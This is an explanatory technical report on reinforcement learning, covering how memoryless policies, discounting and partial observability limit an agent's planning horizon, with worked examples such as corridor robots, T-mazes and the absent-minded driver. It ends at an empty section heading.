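# How memoryless policies limit the planning horizon of learned agents

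## What a policy, a state and a planning horizon are

A memoryless policy is a rule for choosing actions that uses only the current input and keeps nothing from earlier steps. The term is used in reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns to act by trying things and collecting numerical rewards, and in the older mathematics of sequential decisions on which it is based. A simple thermostat, for example, compares the current temperature with a set point and makes no use of earlier temperatures. Engineers like memoryless policies because they take little storage and computation. Some people in AI safety are interested in them because a system that forgets might be unable to carry out a plan over many steps. Whether this is true depends on what "forgetting" and "planning" mean, since each word is used in several senses.

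### A robot in a corridor

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot finding its way around an office building full of similar hallways, then reduces the problem to a corridor of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. The robot recognises cell 3, the goal, when it arrives there, but the other three cells look identical. At each step the robot tries to move east or west. The move works nine times in ten and otherwise goes the opposite way. If an end wall blocks the move, the robot stays where it is.

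The robot is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each step the agent takes an action and the environment returns a reward, a single number (say 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise). The history is the record of what the agent has received, what it has done and what rewards followed. A policy is the rule that turns the information available to the agent into an action, or into probabilities over actions. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a general form in which a policy takes in the whole history as well as the current state, and may change from one time step to the next. A memoryless policy is the special case that ignores the history.

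A state is a description of the situation complete enough that knowing the past would not improve predictions of the future. In the corridor, the cell number is a state because a robot that tries to move east from cell 2 lands in cell 3 with probability 0.9, no matter how it got to cell 2. Mathematicians call this the Markov property. A model of sequential choice with this property is a Markov decision process, or MDP, and it consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards.

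The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes the Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. In chess, the layout of the pieces is not quite a state, because a player may castle only if the king has not moved earlier in the game, so a proper state also lists castling rights. Gazi and colleagues note that one can always declare the entire history to be the state, although the result is usually far too large to work with. So a policy that depends "only on the current state" may still receive a good deal of information about the past.

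An observation is what the agent receives at one step, and it may leave out part of the state. For example, the robot's camera produces the same picture in cells 1, 2 and 4. An MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of states is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, uses the term perceptual aliasing for the problem of different places looking the same, as when one image of a door matches many places in a building and each may require a different action.

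The robot can use its history to estimate where it is. Suppose it starts in one of the three ordinary cells, each equally likely, moves east and does not find the goal. The probabilities for cells 1, 2 and 4 are now 10%, 45% and 45%. It moves east again, still does not find the goal, and the probabilities become 10%, 16% and 74%. This distribution over states is called a belief state and, if computed correctly, contains everything in the history that bears on where the robot is. A move west now has a probability of about 0.68 of reaching the goal, and a move east about 0.22, so the robot should turn round. A fixed rule from pictures to actions cannot make it do so, because the picture is the same as it was two moves ago.

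### Two meanings of "memoryless"

If the robot has a sensor that reads the cell number, "east in cells 1 and 2, west in cell 4" is a memoryless policy that memory would not improve. With only the camera, a memoryless policy must treat all three cells alike. If the policy is always to go east, a robot that starts in cell 4 pushes against the end wall until a move misfires, which takes ten tries on average. Choosing at random between east and west helps somewhat, since the robot sometimes does the right thing in each cell, but Kaelbling and colleagues hold that truly effective behaviour in such a world needs memory.

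The literature uses "memoryless" both for policies that map states to actions and for policies that map observations to actions. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) uses both senses within a few paragraphs, the first for MDPs and the second for POMDPs. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) treats "memoryless", "reactive" and "Markov" as names for policies that act on current observations alone, although in a fully observed problem a "Markov" policy is one that acts on the state. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) also uses the word for policies that act on observations. It acknowledges that these policies are suboptimal in general, but looks for them because the alternatives become impractical to compute. Its policies may also vary with the time step, so they can track time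 but have no other memory.

Much of the disagreement about memoryless agents comes from confusing the state with the observation. People who claim that a memoryless agent can act as well as any other are probably assuming that it receives the state, and those who claim it is badly handicapped, that it receives only an observation. Both can be right, because the agent's limits depend on what its current input contains.

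### How far ahead rewards count

What an agent's training tries to maximise is usually the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{\,n-1} R_{t+n}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, $R_{t+2}$ is the one after that, and so on. The symbol $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so the agent is myopic.

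The discount factor $\gamma$ can be read as a length of time. Discounting by $\gamma$ gives the same expected total reward as not discounting in a run that ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. Such a run lasts $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is the usual rule of thumb for the effective horizon. This is 100 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 20 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$. The horizon in seconds depends on the length of a step. *Reinforcement Learning* points out that 0.95 corresponds to two seconds when each step takes a tenth of a second.

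The rule is approximate because discounting has no cutoff at step 20. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward 20 steps away still counts for about 36% of its full value, and if rewards arrive evenly, about 36% of the total weight lies beyond that point. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, calls $1/(1-\gamma)$ the "quasi-horizon" and uses "effective horizon" for the number of steps that contains half of the total weight, $\ln 2 / \ln(1/\gamma)$. The effective horizon is about 14 steps at $\gamma = 0.95$ and 69 at $\gamma = 0.99$. When $\gamma$ is near 1, it is roughly 0.7 times the quasi-horizon, so the choice of measure matters little as long as figures for one aren't compared with figures for the other.

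Changing $\gamma$ can reverse an agent's choice without any change to its memory. In a fork-in-the-road example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the right-hand branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, so its return is $50\gamma - 50\gamma^2$. This return is 12.5 at $\gamma = 0.5$ but only about 0.5 at $\gamma = 0.99$, where the loss counts almost as much as the gain. The best policy goes left for very small and very large values of $\gamma$ and right for those in between.

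### Looking ahead, looking back

"Planning horizon" has at least two meanings in the literature. *POMRL* (2022) uses "effective planning horizon" for $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is a property of the objective. *Agent Design Space*, a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses "planning horizon" for how far ahead the agent looks when it decides what to do, which is a property of the computation. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses "effective planning window" when it discusses planners that consider only action sequences of some length $W$ from the current state. It uses "effective horizon" for a different quantity, tied to how much experience a learner needs.

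This report uses separate names for three quantities, for clarity. The objective horizon is how far ahead rewards count in what the agent is trained to maximise. Look-ahead depth is how many future steps the agent's computation represents when it makes one decision. Memory length is how far back an observation or action can be and still affect the present choice, with the current input held fixed.

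An agent's objective horizon, look-ahead depth and memory can differ widely. Suppose a designer who knows the corridor works out the best action for every cell in advance, with $\gamma = 0.99$, and stores the answers in a table. The robot reads its cell number and looks up the entry. Its objective horizon is about 100 steps, but its look-ahead depth is zero because the designer did all the planning before the robot was switched on. The robot also remembers nothing.

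A chess program that starts a new search from the current position each turn also keeps no memory of earlier turns, but it may search many moves ahead. The search still usually stops short of the reward that matters, a win that may be dozens of moves away. Such programs stop searching after a set number of moves and, as Hutter describes, use a heuristic estimate of the position in place of the rest of the game.

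*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) tests how a short objective horizon affects agents with long memory. It compares two agents that have to infer something hidden from repeated observations. One values both information and reward when it plans, and the other values reward alone. With the discount factor $\gamma$ at 0.9 or 0.95, both agents became "effectively myopic" on two of the three test problems, and the first agent's advantage disappeared. At 0.99 the advantage returned, with success rates higher by 7 percentage points on one problem and 22 on the other. Raising $\gamma$ increased the value of later payoffs from information, while the kind of observations available to the agents stayed the same.

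*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) formalizes part of this distinction. It defines a policy's memory length as the smallest number $n$ for which the policy's behavior depends only on the last $n$ observations and actions. The count includes the current observation, so a memoryless policy has a memory length of at most 1. The paper defines credit assignment length as the smallest number of future steps over which the best action yields more total reward than the alternatives. This is a property of tasks and policies, so it is not the same as the objective horizon. But if the objective stops counting rewards before the best action's total exceeds the others, training gives the agent no reason to prefer that action.

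Memory length and credit assignment length can differ widely in the same test problem. In the Passive T-Maze, which Ni and colleagues built to test memory separately from credit assignment, a signal at the start of a corridor determines the correct turn at the far end. An agent may have to remember the signal for 1,500 steps, yet the credit assignment length is 1. In Umbrella Length, an older test problem, an early choice about carrying an umbrella matters only when the run ends, so the memory length is 1 and the credit assignment length is the full 100 steps. An agent that acts only on its current observation can therefore, in principle, solve a problem whose reward comes 100 steps later.

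*Unraveling the Complexity of Memory in RL Agents* (Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues, 2024) cites these definitions but deliberately treats memory and credit assignment as one, on the grounds that both link events separated in time. That seems reasonable for testing memory architectures, which is the paper's purpose. It doesn't work for studying whether forgetting shortens plans, because that requires comparing the two.

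### Memory at run time and memory in the weights

A learned policy's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. They are also a kind of "memory", but not the kind meant here. *Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes these parameters, which a learning algorithm updates more slowly, from the agent's internal state, which changes at every step as observations come in. After thousands of practice runs, the corridor robot's weights may encode that going east usually leads to reward, but they hold no record of where the robot has been on today's run. Wiping the internal state between steps doesn't change the weights, so the robot keeps any habit it learned in training because that habit increased long-term reward.

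Cherepanov and colleagues similarly distinguish knowledge that an agent uses within one episode (a single run) from skills that it carries between episodes. They also warn against judging memory by the size of the input. A plain neural network and a recurrent one both take in one step at a time, but the recurrent network passes internal activations from each step to the next, so old input can still affect what it does. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can also use earlier input because it rereads a stretch of recent input, called its context window.

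The AI safety researcher Abram Demski has observed that not remembering the past and not looking ahead to the future are different properties, which only seem to go together when everything relevant happens inside one short episode. An agent can be myopic and have a memory, or be memoryless without being myopic. He thought the second combination was the odder of the two, though the corridor robot with its table of answers is an example of it.

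Making a policy memoryless reduces its memory length by definition. Under what conditions, if any, does it also reduce the objective horizon or the look-ahead depth?

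## When the current state is enough to plan far ahead

An agent that receives the full state of an MDP gains nothing from remembering the past, however distant the rewards it is working towards. This follows from a 1950s theorem about finite MDPs, which have finitely many states and actions. If the objective is a discounted sum of rewards, such an MDP always has an optimal policy that is memoryless, deterministic (the same state always leads to the same action) and stationary (the rule never changes over time). Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (1995), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, credit the result to the mathematician Richard Bellman and state that some stationary policy does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state. Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, note that the agent need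 not consult the history of states or randomise.

### Why the past drops out

$V^*(s)$ is the highest expected return that any policy, even one with unlimited memory, can get from state $s$. The proof shows that some memoryless policy reaches this value in every state.

Two agents can arrive in the same state by different routes. They then have the same options, and by the Markov property, any way of acting from then on leads to the same distribution of future states and rewards for both. Neither can change the rewards it has already collected. The best return still available is therefore the same for both, which is why $V^*$ depends only on the current state $s$.

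The return from now on is the next reward plus $\gamma$ times the return from the following step. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, the best the agent can hope for is therefore the expected immediate reward, $r(s,a)$, plus $\gamma$ times the average of $V^*$ over the states that might come next. Choosing the best action gives the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big]$$

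Here $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Littman and colleagues write the same equation with costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise.

Now let $\pi^*(s)$ be an action that maximizes the bracket, with a fixed choice in case of a tie. The bracket depends only on the current state, the action and what may follow, so the policy doesn't require memory of the past. It doesn't require randomness either, because the value of a random mix of actions is the average of their values, which can't exceed the largest.

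It remains to check that this rule really earns $V^*$. If the agent follows it for $n$ steps, applying the equation $n$ times gives

$$V^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} R_n\right] + \gamma^n\, \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(S_n)\right]$$

where $S_n$ is the state after $n$ steps. The last term shrinks to nothing as $n$ grows, because $\gamma$ is below 1 and the values in a finite MDP cannot grow without limit. What remains is the return of the memoryless rule. It equals $V^*(s)$, which by definition no policy with memory can beat.

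This argument holds however far off the rewards are. Memory could help only by improving the agent's predictions, and the current state already contains all the information from the past that could improve them.

### A walk of fifty steps

Suppose an agent stands at one end of a corridor. It can take a reward of 1 where it is, or walk 50 steps to the far end and take a reward of 10. Taking either reward ends the run. Every move succeeds, and the agent can see which cell it is in.

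The walk is worth $10\gamma^{50}$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ this is 6.05, so the agent walks. At $\gamma = 0.95$ it is 0.77, so the agent takes the reward of 1. The choice changes at a discount factor of about 0.955. Both agents are memoryless, and a perfect record of the past would not change either agent's choice.

The walking agent can keep going without remembering what it set out to do. At the cell 30 steps along, with 20 still to go, walking on is worth $10 \times 0.99^{20}$, or 8.18, and going back for the 1 is worth $0.99^{30}$, or 0.74. The agent therefore walks on, as it would if someone had just put it there. The agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ can also make a long walk, depending on where it starts. It turns back for the 1 from two steps along, but from three steps along it walks the remaining 47.

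In this example, the designer computes the value of 6.05 before the agent acts. Value iteration, one of the methods that Littman and colleagues describe, finds the best value of each state for an agent with one step left, then uses those values to solve the case of two steps left, and so on. After one pass, the far cell has a value of 10 and the start cell a value of 1. Each further pass carries the discounted 10 one cell nearer to the start, which it reaches on pass 51. A designer who stops at pass 50 gets a table whose entry for the start cell is "take the 1", even though the discount factor is still 0.99. A plan can therefore be short because of too little advance computation rather than too little memory.

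The theorem guarantees that a good memoryless policy exists, but not that anyone can find it. Littman and colleagues report that the time needed to solve an MDP grows only polynomially with the number of states, but that the methods with this guarantee run extremely slowly in practice. The number of states can also be astronomical, as in chess. An agent may plan badly for these reasons even though it doesn't need a record of its past to plan well.

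### Deadlines the agent cannot see

The theorem assumes that the state includes everything relevant to future rewards. A task can violate this assumption even when the agent sees the whole physical scene, for example if the task has a deadline.

Suppose a run lasts five steps and the agent can't see how many are left. It can do a short job, which takes one step for a reward of 1, or a long job, which takes two steps for a reward of 3 on completion. Always choosing the long job earns 6, because the run ends halfway through the third one. A policy that tracks the time does two long jobs and then a short one, and earns 7. A memoryless policy can improve slightly on 6 by choosing at random. If it picks the short job about 24% of the time, it earns about 6.3 on average, the most any fixed mix can earn. So the theorem's claims that memory and randomness are never needed both fail here.

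Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that in any task with a real deadline, the remaining time is part of the state. An agent that doesn't receive it faces a POMDP, because it can't distinguish moments that differ only in the time left. In their smallest example, the agent can stay where it is for no reward, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap that gives a reward of -1 on every later step. An agent that sees the remaining time waits until the last step to jump, but in a run of ten steps, for example, an agent that doesn't see it does best never to jump.

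Pardo and colleagues also ran PPO, a standard learning algorithm, on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time as an extra input. This input improved performance and stability on several of the tasks, most clearly without discounting. A one-legged hopping robot, whose reward grew with distance, learned to throw itself forward as time ran out.

Training without a clock can go wrong even where the best policy doesn't need one. In a small grid world with three steps per run, an agent trained without a clock headed for goals it had no time to reach. Its learning rule had passed each goal's value back from cell to cell regardless of the time left, so the agent overvalued cells from which it couldn't reach a goal in time.

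Researchers often impose time limits that are not part of the task, so that the learner can restart from a variety of situations. Pardo and colleagues show that when such a limit cuts a run short, the learner should add the estimated value of the last state to the rewards collected so far, instead of treating the cut as the end of the task. With this correction, a hopping robot trained on runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps. The estimated value accounted for rewards beyond the end of any training run, just as $V^*(s')$ accounts for future rewards in the Bellman equation.

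### Goals that come in an order

Suppose a robot has to fetch a key from the far end of a corridor and bring it back to the door, and its only input is its position. In each cell between the two ends, it should go one way before it has the key and the other way afterwards. A rule with one fixed action per cell can take it to the key or back to the door, but not both. Tossing a coin to choose the direction in each of these cells eventually works, but in a corridor ten steps long the round trip takes 200 steps on average instead of 20.

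Adding one bit to the input, for whether the robot has the key, solves the problem. The best rule given position and bit is memoryless again, with the robot going out until it has the key and then coming back. If the robot can see the key in its own gripper, the bit is already part of the state. The robot has to store the bit itself only when it can't observe whether it has done the errand, for example if its task is to inspect the far wall and return. A longer errand, such as visiting ten places in a fixed order, needs a counter of how many places the robot has visited.

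### Copying someone who pauses

Imitation learning aims to reproduce a pattern of behaviour instead of maximising a sum of rewards, so the theorem doesn't directly apply. Suppose a demonstrator always pauses for exactly four steps at one spot and then moves on. The recordings for that spot contain four instances of "stay" for every "go", so a memoryless imitator learns to leave with probability 1/5 at each step. Its average pause is correct, but it pauses for exactly four steps with probability $(4/5)^4 \times 1/5$, or about 8%. It leaves at once 20% of the time and stays for more than eight steps 13% of the time. Any other leaving probability would produce the four-step pause even less often.

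A counter that starts on arrival fixes this, but whether the imitator needs one depends on what the task rewards. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that in a fully observed Markov environment, a suitable memoryless policy can visit each state as often as the demonstrator does, even if the demonstrator uses memory. If the reward depends only on how often the robot visits each state, the imitator may do just as well. If something else in the task depends on exact timing, such as a machine that needs four steps to finish, the state should include that machine's progress.

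The clock, the bit and the counter each add a variable $m$ to the agent's input, which becomes the pair $(s, m)$. A fixed rule updates $m$ from its old value and whatever just happened. If the pair is enough to predict the future and score the task, it is a state in the full sense, and the theorem applies to it. This makes the problem larger, since a clock with $T$ readings multiplies the number of states by up to $T$. The policy is still memoryless if $m$ is kept outside the agent, as with a clock on the wall, but not if the agent keeps it internally, as with a count. Either way, the amount of memory need not grow with the length of the plan. For example, the robot with the key needs one bit whether the corridor is ten steps long or ten thousand.

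### Several actions at once

A policy can also follow a course of action without memory by choosing several actions at once. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (Zhao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) used this approach, which it calls action chunking, to control a pair of inexpensive robot arms. With ten minutes of demonstrations, the robot learned six difficult tasks, such as slotting a battery into place and opening a translucent condiment cup, with success rates of 80–90%.

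In the pause example, a policy that chooses five actions on arrival can choose "stay" four times and then "go", which matches the demonstrator every time without tracking how long the robot has waited. A chunk that started in the middle of the pause would bring back the old problem, because the policy would have no information about how much of the pause had passed. The queue of remaining actions also persists between steps. The last of the five actions depends on an observation that is four steps old, so the robot as a whole has a short memory even though its policy network has none.

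Nearly every large robot-control policy now uses chunking, and one common explanation is that human demonstrators act in smooth, connected sequences that a memoryless policy can't reproduce. Lazzati and colleagues tested this on 90 simulated manipulation tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. They trained a policy to predict 20 actions from one observation, then measured how well observations of different ages predicted what the person did. The observation from ten steps earlier predicted best. The demonstrators were therefore not memoryless, because if they had acted on the current observation alone, an older one could not have predicted their actions better.

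That supports half of the explanation. The other half, that the robot has to commit to a whole sequence, failed when tested. A policy that chose one action at a time, always from an observation a fixed number of steps old, did at least as well as the chunked policy on average across the 90 tasks. In some other settings, a fixed delay explained only part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an effect like that of combining many models, because a chunked policy learns to predict actions from observations of many different ages. When they ran the chunked policy one action at a time with random delays, it matched ordinary chunking in every simulated and real setting they tried.

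Earlier theoretical work found that chunking helps even when the demonstrator is memoryless and the whole state is visible, because it can slow the build-up of small errors. The success of chunking is therefore poor evidence that robots need to remember much. It shows more clearly that the newest observation is not always the best one for imitating a person.

### What long-range competence reveals about a policy

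The agent in the fifty-step walk needed a table with one entry per cell, which contained very little knowledge of the world. An agent that can pursue many different long-range goals needs far more knowledge. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that such an agent's policy must contain enough information to reconstruct a world model, meaning an estimate of the transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$.

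Their environment is finite and fully observed, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of sub-goals to achieve in order, or a choice between several such sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then anyone who can put goals to the agent and watch its choices can work out each transition probability with an error of at most

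$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability. For a move that works nine times in ten, with $n = 51$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.06. Greater depth or a lower failure rate makes the bound tighter.

The proof uses a bet. Take the corridor robot from the previous section, with a sensor that reads its cell number, and suppose an observer wants to estimate how often "east" takes it from cell 2 to cell 3. The observer sets a goal that the robot can meet either by starting with action $a$ and then getting at most $k$ successes in a hundred tries of the move, or by starting with action $b$ and then getting more than $k$. The robot can't influence how many tries succeed, so an optimal robot's first action shows which result is more likely. It starts with $b$ when $k is low and switches to $a$ when $k$ reaches the median number of successes. If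 the true probability is 0.9, the median is 90. Subtracting a half and dividing by the number of tries gives an estimate of 0.895.

Richens and colleagues also consider a myopic agent, one that is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step. Its policy puts no limits on any single transition probability, because an observer who sees only the agent's choices can never rule out that all the actions available in a state have identical effects. If they did, every choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. The choices may show that one action is at least as likely as another to reach some state, but not how likely either is.

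Memory makes no difference to this contrast. The paper's definition of an agent allows policies that use the whole history, because goals with an order generally require it, and includes memoryless policies as a special case. Using the whole history does not make the myopic agent's policy more informative. For the competent agent, the procedure uses only the first action of each run, before there is any history. The optimal policy in the proof also needs almost no memory. After its prescribed first action, it uses only the current state to go to the chosen state, try the chosen action and repeat. So what an observer can recover depends on the range and depth of the goals that the agent can achieve, and the knowledge must already be in the policy when the run begins.

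The theorem does not show that the agent uses this knowledge to plan. A table with an entry for every combination of state and goal would satisfy the theorem with a look-ahead depth of zero. The theorem also does not apply to an agent with one distant goal, like the walker in the corridor, whose choice at the start shows only that $10\gamma^{50} > 1$.

Richens and colleagues recovered models from agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. With goals of depth up to 600, the recovered models' average error fell from 0.155 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience to 0.031 for agents with 10,000. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow for. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices. But because these agents planned with an explicit model of the environment,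 it doesn't show that an agent built without one will acquire it.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise, provided that $\delta$ is below one half, and to agents that receive observations instead of states. The extension to observations holds even in an environment where every state looks the same, because the goals in the proof have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually have tried "east" in cell 2 a hundred times, and its chance of getting more than 90 successes is the same as that of an agent that can see where it is. The agent needs knowledge only to choose which side of the bet to take at the start.

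This makes the result narrower than it first appears, as Cifuentes acknowledges. The goals must refer to true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred to observations, an agent in an environment where all states look alike could be optimal without knowing any of the transition probabilities. A penalty for slowness might also make the theorem false, since wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

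## What is lost when the current input hides part of the world

A memoryless policy has to treat two states alike if they produce the same observation, as the corridor robot did when it had only a camera. This perceptual aliasing sometimes causes the agent to act wrongly. The agent also can't use what it observes now to make a better choice later, unless the same information is visible again.

### A cue at the start of a maze

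Suppose a corridor ends in a T-junction. One arm holds a reward of 1 and the other holds nothing, and a sign at the entrance shows which arm has the reward. The reward is in each arm half the time, and the junction looks the same in both cases.

A memoryless policy turns left at the junction with some fixed probability $q$, so its chance of success is $\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1-q) = \tfrac12$ for any $q$ and any corridor length. An agent that stores one bit, for "left" or "right", succeeds every time, regardless of the corridor's length.

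Now suppose that reading the sign costs 0.1. Without discounting, the expected returns are:

| | Reads the sign | Walks past it |
|---|---|---|
| One bit of memory | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Memoryless | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The agent with memory gains 0.4 by reading the sign. The memoryless agent loses 0.1, so its best policy is to ignore the sign.

A longer objective horizon would not change the memoryless agent's behaviour, though the agent may look short-sighted because it refuses a small penalty that could lead to a larger reward. Reading the sign does not increase its return at any corridor length or discount factor. For an agent that remembers, reading the sign when the junction is $L$ steps away raises the return by $\tfrac12\gamma^L$, which exceeds the penalty of 0.1 as long as $\gamma^L$ is above 0.2. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this holds for corridors of up to 160 steps.

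Gathering information for later use is therefore the first long-range behaviour to disappear. Other long-range behaviour can survive if the current input shows the agent's progress. A memoryless agent can still walk fifty steps to a larger reward, or fetch a key that it can see in its gripper once it has picked it up.

### How badly a memoryless policy can do

Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that confusing two states can be enough to ruin a policy. In their example, the states look identical to the agent, which has two actions, and a different one is right in each state. The right action earns a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state. The wrong action earns $-R$ and leaves the agent where it is.

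An agent that sees the state collects $R$ at every step, for a return of $R/(1-\gamma)$. An agent that always takes the same action gets $R$ once at best, and then $-R$ forever. The difference is $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$. With $R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the returns are:

| Policy | First action is right | First action is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the state | 100 | does not happen |
| Always the same action | −98 | −100 |
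| Tosses a coin at each step | 0 on average | 0 on average |
| Alternates between the actions | 100 | 98 |

(For the coin, the figure is the average over both possible first actions.)

Singh and colleagues note that the loss grows without limit as $R$ increases, partly because a larger $R$ makes every gain and loss larger. The ranking of the policies is more informative. Tossing a coin beats always taking the same action because the coin is right half the time in both states, whereas an agent with a fixed action gets stuck repeating its mistake. In a fully observed MDP, randomising never beats the best deterministic policy. Alternating between the actions does almost as well as seeing the state, although it requires only one bit of memory, which the agent flips at each step.

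Aliasing also makes it harder to define the best policy. An MDP has a policy that is best from every state. Singh and colleagues give a four-state example in which the agent has a choice at only one observation, and making one action more likely there raises the value of a second observation but lowers the value of a third. The best memoryless policy then depends on where the agent starts. Later work often avoids this problem by comparing policies by their average reward per step.

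The same paper describes a problem with TD(0), a common learning method that estimates the value of an observation from the next reward plus the estimated value of the next observation. Suppose two observations both lead to a third with no immediate reward. After the first, a reward of 2 always follows one step later, but after the second it doesn't. TD(0) gives the first two observations the same value because the third, aliased observation looks the same either way. This happens even if $\gamma$ is close to 1, so a learning method can make an agent neglect delayed consequences that its objective counts almost in full.

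### The absent-minded driver

A driver on a motorway has to leave at the second of two identical intersections. Leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second 4, and missing both 1. At each intersection, the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced this puzzle in 1997.

If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each intersection, the expected payoff is

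$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

The driver's expected payoff is highest when the probability of continuing at each intersection is $p = 2/3$, where it equals $4/3$. Always leaving earns 0 and always continuing earns 1, so the driver should randomise. A driver who could remember passing the first intersection would earn 4.

Forgetting does more harm to the driver as the journey gets longer. Suppose the driver must leave at the last of $n$ identical intersections. The best probability of continuing at each one is $(n-1)/n$, and the driver then leaves at the right place with probability $\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{n-1}\frac{1}{n}$. This is 25% when $n=2$ and 3.9% when $n=10$. The same calculation applies to the imitator that had to pause for exactly four steps. In the T-maze, a longer corridor does not make forgetting more harmful, because the junction looks different from the corridor and the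 agent knows when to turn, though not which way. Forgetting therefore does the most harm to long plans that contain many decisions that look alike but require different actions.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, treat the driver as a case of imperfect recall, in which an agent forgets something it once knew or did. They point out that a single agent with perfect recall never does strictly better by randomising, even if it can't see everything. Their examples of why an agent might forget include privacy rules that stop a driver-assistance system from keeping data on the human driver, and tests in simulations that the agent won't remember later.

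The driver's payoff is a polynomial in $p$. Tewolde and colleagues show that, with imperfect recall, the expected payoff of any strategy is a polynomial in its action probabilities, with degree at most the number of decisions in one run. They also show how to turn any polynomial into a decision problem of this kind. Maximising polynomials is hard, so finding the best strategy is hard too, even if the agent makes at most three decisions and cannot tell them apart.

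### Finding the best memoryless policy

Michael Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best memoryless policy for a POMDP is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists think that none exists. The problem is difficult because changing the action at one observation changes where the agent goes next. This changes which hidden states are likely to lie behind the other observations, and may change the best actions there. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* notes that a search can therefore stop at a policy that no small change improves, even though a better one exists. It also proves that the best policy never has to mix more actions at an observation than there are states that could produce it, so an observation that identifies the state requires no randomising.

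Unlimited memory makes the computation harder still. In *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) consider whether an agent can reach a target with at least a given probability. If the agent may use unlimited memory, no algorithm can answer this question for every POMDP. If the agent has a fixed amount of memory, or none, algorithms exist but may be very slow. Restricting memory can therefore make a good policy easier to find, although it can also lower the best achievable return.

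Asadi and colleagues also give an example in which an agent can choose randomly instead of counting steps. At each step the agent either waits or commits, and it sees nothing that tells it which of two states it is in. It starts in the first state, and waiting eventually moves it to the second. Committing succeeds in the second state but fails permanently in the first. Suppose each wait has a 50% chance of moving the agent to the second state. An agent that counts can wait six times and then commit, which takes seven steps and succeeds 98.4% of the time. A memoryless agent that commits with probability 1% at each step succeeds 98.0% of the time but takes 100 steps on average.

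Randomising makes this agent only slightly less reliable but much slower, so the loss depends on how much the objective discounts delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the memoryless agent can achieve a value of at most about 0.75, and only by committing more hastily, compared with 0.93 for the agent that counts.

Recent algorithms can find good memoryless policies for fairly large problems. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* describes one that changes the rule for a single time step, updates its estimates, and moves to the neighbouring time step, sweeping forwards and backwards through the run. No change lowers the expected return, and the algorithm stops when no change to a single step can improve the policy. On a randomly generated problem with 200 states, it took 0.7 seconds to reach a policy that a standard gradient method took 516 seconds to find. It took about 15 seconds on a problem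 with 500 states, 100 observations and 50 time steps.

The algorithm guarantees only a local optimum, and nobody can check every policy in problems of this size, since one medium-sized test problem has about $10^{400}$ memoryless policies. In the experiments for *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026), the researchers considered existing tools for both deterministic and randomised memoryless policies, but the performance was unsatisfactory, so they switched to a solver that allows memory.

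### Problems where little is lost

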